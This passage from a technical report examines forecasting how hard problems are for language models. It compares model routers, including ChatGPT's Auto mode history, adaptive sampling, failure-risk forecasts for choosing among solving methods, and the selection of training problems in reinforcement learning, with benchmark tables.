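| Always DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router with λ = 0.1 matched high effort's accuracy at 69% lower cost, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of up to 70%. Most of that saving is possible without forecasts, since always using medium effort costs 71% less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router was 0.7 points more accurate than medium effort and cost 7% more.

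Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, called a cascade. It uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the probe gives that model at least a 60% chance of success, and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort otherwise. The cascade matched the accuracy of always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and cost 17% less. That is a better estimate of what the forecasts themselves saved, though it may be slightly optimistic because a user has to choose the threshold before seeing the test results.

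The benefit was clearest with λ = 0, when the router ignored cost. It was more accurate than any single option and still cost 35% less than high effort, so the probes had detected some differences in what the models were good at.

The perfect router picks the cheapest option that turned out to be correct, or the cheapest overall if none was. It sent 87% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the router with λ = 0.1 sent only 40%. Better probes could close only part of this gap, because the perfect router also benefits from answers that were correct by luck.

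On GSM8K, routing didn't help. Always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, and the router needed $0.47 for the same accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the router solved 28, as many as always using high effort, at about 35% lower cost, by using high effort for only 16 problems. That result could easily be luck. Medium effort solved 25 of the 30, so if high effort solved the same 25 and three more, a random choice of 16 problems would include all three about one time in seven.

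### Routers in deployed products

The best-known deployed router came with GPT-5 in August 2025. For each question, it chose either a fast model or a slower one that reasons first. OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

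On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. In a release note quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo presented it as a way to cut costs.

The router became optional for paying users. By GPT-5.4 it was in a "Configure" menu, and The Decoder reported that many users had found the routing opaque. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 still lists automatic switching as a setting users can turn on or off. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to control how much the model thinks about an answer, and its help page for GPT-6 also describes users choosing how much ChatGPT thinks.

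This history doesn't show that the router's forecasts were poor, because product decisions also depend on waiting times, costs and users' dislike of sudden changes in style between answers. But when users set the effort themselves, they have to do the forecasting, and people forecast only slightly better than chance in Carlini's challenge.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

The same kind of forecast can set the number of answers in a majority vote. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, from February 2026, introduces a method called ACTSC that does this. While the model reads the problem, a probe reads activations from its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If the probe rates the problem as easy, the model answers once, and otherwise it samples a variable number of answers.

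*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) trains the probe once, on the difficulty labels in the MATH dataset. Those labels describe difficulty for people, so the probe may allocate many samples to a problem that people find hard but the model always solves.

Suppose a vote normally uses five answers, and the probe marks 60% of the problems as easy, so they get only one. The average falls from 5 answers to 2.6, a 48% reduction. The effect on accuracy depends on which problems the probe marks. For a question with two possible answers, four more votes add less than one point if the model's success rate is 0.99, but raise accuracy from 80% to 94% if it is 0.8. The probe therefore has to find problems that the model almost never gets wrong, which is harder than finding those that are easier than average.

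A simple alternative is to sample two answers and stop if they agree. If this settles all the easy problems and the others still need five answers, the average is 3.2 answers per problem. The probe would then use only 19% fewer answers than this rule, which needs no training and no access to activations.

GPS, the small predictor that Qu and colleagues train alongside a language model, can also divide up samples once training has finished. They measure success by pass@k, for which the gain from one more sample after k samples is

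pass@(k + 1) − pass@k = p(1 − p)^k

This is the probability that the first k samples all fail and the next one succeeds. It is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), so the problems that benefit most become harder as the number of samples grows:

| Samples already planned | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
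| 7 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 15 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qu and colleagues used predicted difficulty to take fewer samples on test problems that were easy or probably unsolvable, and more on those that were hard but solvable. In the best cases, this reduced computation by 36.4% without lowering pass@k, or raised pass@k by a relative 3.2% (for example, from 60% to about 62%) with the same number of samples. The predictions were less accurate on subjects far from the training problems.

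A high pass@k is useful only if something can identify the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program. If the tests run after each sample, the system can stop at the first success, and a problem with p = 0.9 takes 1.1 samples on average without any forecast. Forecasts then mainly help the system decide when to give up. They save more samples when the system has to request them all in advance.

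### Low success does not mean that effort will help

The formula above assumes that extra effort means more attempts of the same kind. When it means a stronger model or a different procedure, the benefit is the difference between two success rates. Suppose a system can afford to use a stronger model on one of these three problems:

| Problem | Cheap model | Stronger model | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
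| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A router using only a perfect forecast of the cheap model's success would send problem A to the stronger model, because the cheap model is most likely to fail on A. This gains nothing, since the stronger model is no more likely to solve A. Sending problem B instead would add 0.6 expected solutions.

*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, from August 2026, tested this distinction on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, worked on every problem in four ways: a direct attempt, repeated self-correction, a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and a group of agents that discussed candidate solutions. After seeing its own direct answer, the model estimated the risk that the answer was wrong. The paper then measured how well this one score predicted four different things.

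| What the score has to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct attempt fails | 43.4% | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| It fails, but another method works | 36.0% | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| The planner team is the cheapest method that works | 8.8% | 0.726 | 0.167 |
| Only the group discussion works | 4.2% | 0.764 | 0.104 |

Average precision is roughly the share of selected problems that are the right ones, averaged over different cut-offs. Guessing would score about the figure in the second column. Average precision falls steeply partly because the last two cases are rare, since in every row it is about twice what guessing would give. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of a real loss. That loss makes sense because problems that only the group discussion can solve and problems that nothing can solve both have a high risk of failure.

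The paper also tested complete policies on 423 held-out problems:

| Policy | Solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always a direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Always self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Always the planner team | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Always the group discussion | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| gpt-oss-120b picks the method | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Self-correction if forecast is below 70% | 78.0% | 45,000 |
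| Cheapest method that worked | 92.4% | 101,100 |

Asking gpt-oss-120b to pick the method gave lower accuracy and used more tokens than always using self-correction. It chose a method that used more tokens than necessary on 33% of the problems and one that was too weak on 18%. Telling it the methods' average token use and giving it examples raised accuracy to 78.3%, but raised its average token use to 88,600.

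The policy in the sixth row uses a forecast that the model makes before it answers. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* correctly presents this policy as a clear improvement on letting the model pick. But it used only 5% fewer tokens than always using self-correction, and its solve rate was 0.5 points lower. The saving was small partly because every problem without a usable forecast went to self-correction.

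The last row shows how much a good forecast of benefit could help. Choosing the right method each time would solve more problems than the group discussion alone, with about a sixth of the tokens. Some of that advantage comes from hindsight, as it does with the perfect router.

### Choosing problems for training

In training, the simple rule is to pick problems at random, and the expensive alternative is dynamic sampling, which uses extra rollouts to find mixed groups. MoPPS, DPS and GPS try to get the benefit of dynamic sampling from forecasts. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models:

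| Training problems and model | Random | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS | DPS | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 48.57 | 52.00 | 51.83 | 52.13 | – |
| MATH, 7B | 59.31 | 62.42 | 62.20 | 63.13 | – |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 54.9 | 56.5 | 55.4 | – | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR, 7B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 65.9 | – | 67.4 |

For the 1.5B model on MATH, Qu and colleagues found that MoPPS got 95% of dynamic sampling's improvement over random selection with about a quarter of the rollouts (737,000 compared with 2.9 million). Mao and colleagues report that runs with the same model took 27 hours with random selection, 32 with DPS and 89 with dynamic sampling. DPS took longer than random selection because it produced a better model, which wrote longer answers. The two papers give identical results for random selection and dynamic sampling, so they probably share those baseline runs and don't independently confirm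 each other.

MoPPS did much worse on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems, where it achieved only about 30% of dynamic sampling's improvement over random selection. One likely reason is that training visits each problem less often when the pool is larger. Also, accuracy under random selection collapsed during training on MATH, probably because the model's answers lost their variety, so part of MoPPS's advantage there may have come from avoiding that collapse.

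Selecting problems can also help training algorithms that don't compare answers within a group. Qu and colleagues tested MoPPS on number puzzles with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, using one answer per problem. Accuracy was 69.1% with MoPPS and 62.3% with random selection. Dynamic sampling can't work in this setting because it needs both right and wrong answers to the same problem.

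Zhou and colleagues, in the *DARE* paper, found that selection speeds up training but adds little to the final result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several forecasting methods, all aiming for problems with a success rate of 0.5, and tested it on MATH-500:

| How the method chose problems | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 67.4% |
| Earlier results, unweighted | 67.9% |
| Uncertainty in the model's answers | 69.0% |
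| Similarity to freshly measured problems | 69.4% |
| MoPPS | 69.7% |
| The model's own stated forecast | 69.8% |
| Earlier results, reweighted by DARE | 69.8% |

Selecting problems by the model's own forecasts tied for first place, but those problems were hardly closer to a success rate of 0.5 than random ones, so accurate forecasting can't explain the 2.4-point gain. The gain is only 12 of 500 problems, and every method is compared with the same random run, so bad luck in that run could make them all look better. The more accurate forecasts, from MoPPS and the method based on similar problems, did help the model reach a given accuracy in fewer training steps than its own forecasts did.

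Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this, but its baseline may be wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding DARE's problem selection to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 50.9% to 59.2%. On three of the four, however, the baseline scores (77.6, 45.8 and 13.2) are the same as those the paper reports for the much smaller 1.5B model. If those scores are a mistake, the gain looks larger than it should.

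### Screening with a few rollouts

A trainer can find useful problems by having the model attempt each one a few times, instead of predicting which will be useful. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) generates four to eight answers per problem, drops the problem if all are right or all are wrong, and otherwise generates the rest of a larger group. To save time, it generates the remaining answers for one batch together with the first answers for the next.

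Suppose the full group has 24 answers, the screening run has eight, and half of the problems pass. Each problem that passes then takes

8/0.5 + 16 = 32 rollouts

Generating all 24 answers for every candidate and keeping the same problems would take 48 rollouts per useful group, while a perfect forecast would take 24. Real forecasts can come close to 24. Mao and colleagues report that on many of their tasks, about 90% of the problems DPS selected gave mixed groups. At that rate, a useful group would take about 27 rollouts.

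Screening uses the current model, so it works on problems without any records and can't go out of date. But it saves less when the full group is small, and a short screening run misses many hard problems. With four answers, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 passes only 34% of the time, compared with 88% for a success rate of 0.5. A trainer could use forecasts to choose which problems to screen.

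Zhang and colleagues report that screening made training two to six times faster without reducing accuracy. However, in a notice dated 5 September 2025, they warn that they are investigating an issue in the preprint and that its results may change.

### Whether to aim for a success rate of one half

All these methods favour problems on which the current model gets mixed results, and several aim for p = 0.5, where a single GRPO update is largest. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether this is also the best target over a whole training run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and averaged the results of three runs per method:

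| Problems used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, in ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| All, from easy to hard as measured before training | 65.2% |
| Always those with 3 to 5 correct answers out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Gradually harder, up to 2 to 4 correct out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Gradually harder, up to 1 to 3 correct out of 8 | 64.1% |

Staying at medium difficulty was no better than ordinary GRPO. Moving on to moderately harder problems helped in all three runs, but going one stage further removed the gain. The fixed order from easy to hard also did better than staying at medium difficulty, even though its success-rate estimates went out of date. At one point, the next 500 problems had an average success rate of 0.56, up from the 0.40 measured before training.

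The differences are small and come from one small model and one set of school mathematics problems. The comparison somewhat favors the first three methods, because Li and colleagues report the best test result from any point in those runs. For the fourth, they used separate problems to decide when to stop.

Li and colleagues also generated eight answers to each problem before deciding whether to train on it, so their method saves no rollouts. A forecaster could reduce the computation, but it would need to predict each problem's success rate as well as its rank. In their ordinary GRPO run, the problem rankings at the start and end had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, yet only 56 of the 270 problems that began at medium difficulty were still at medium difficulty at the end.
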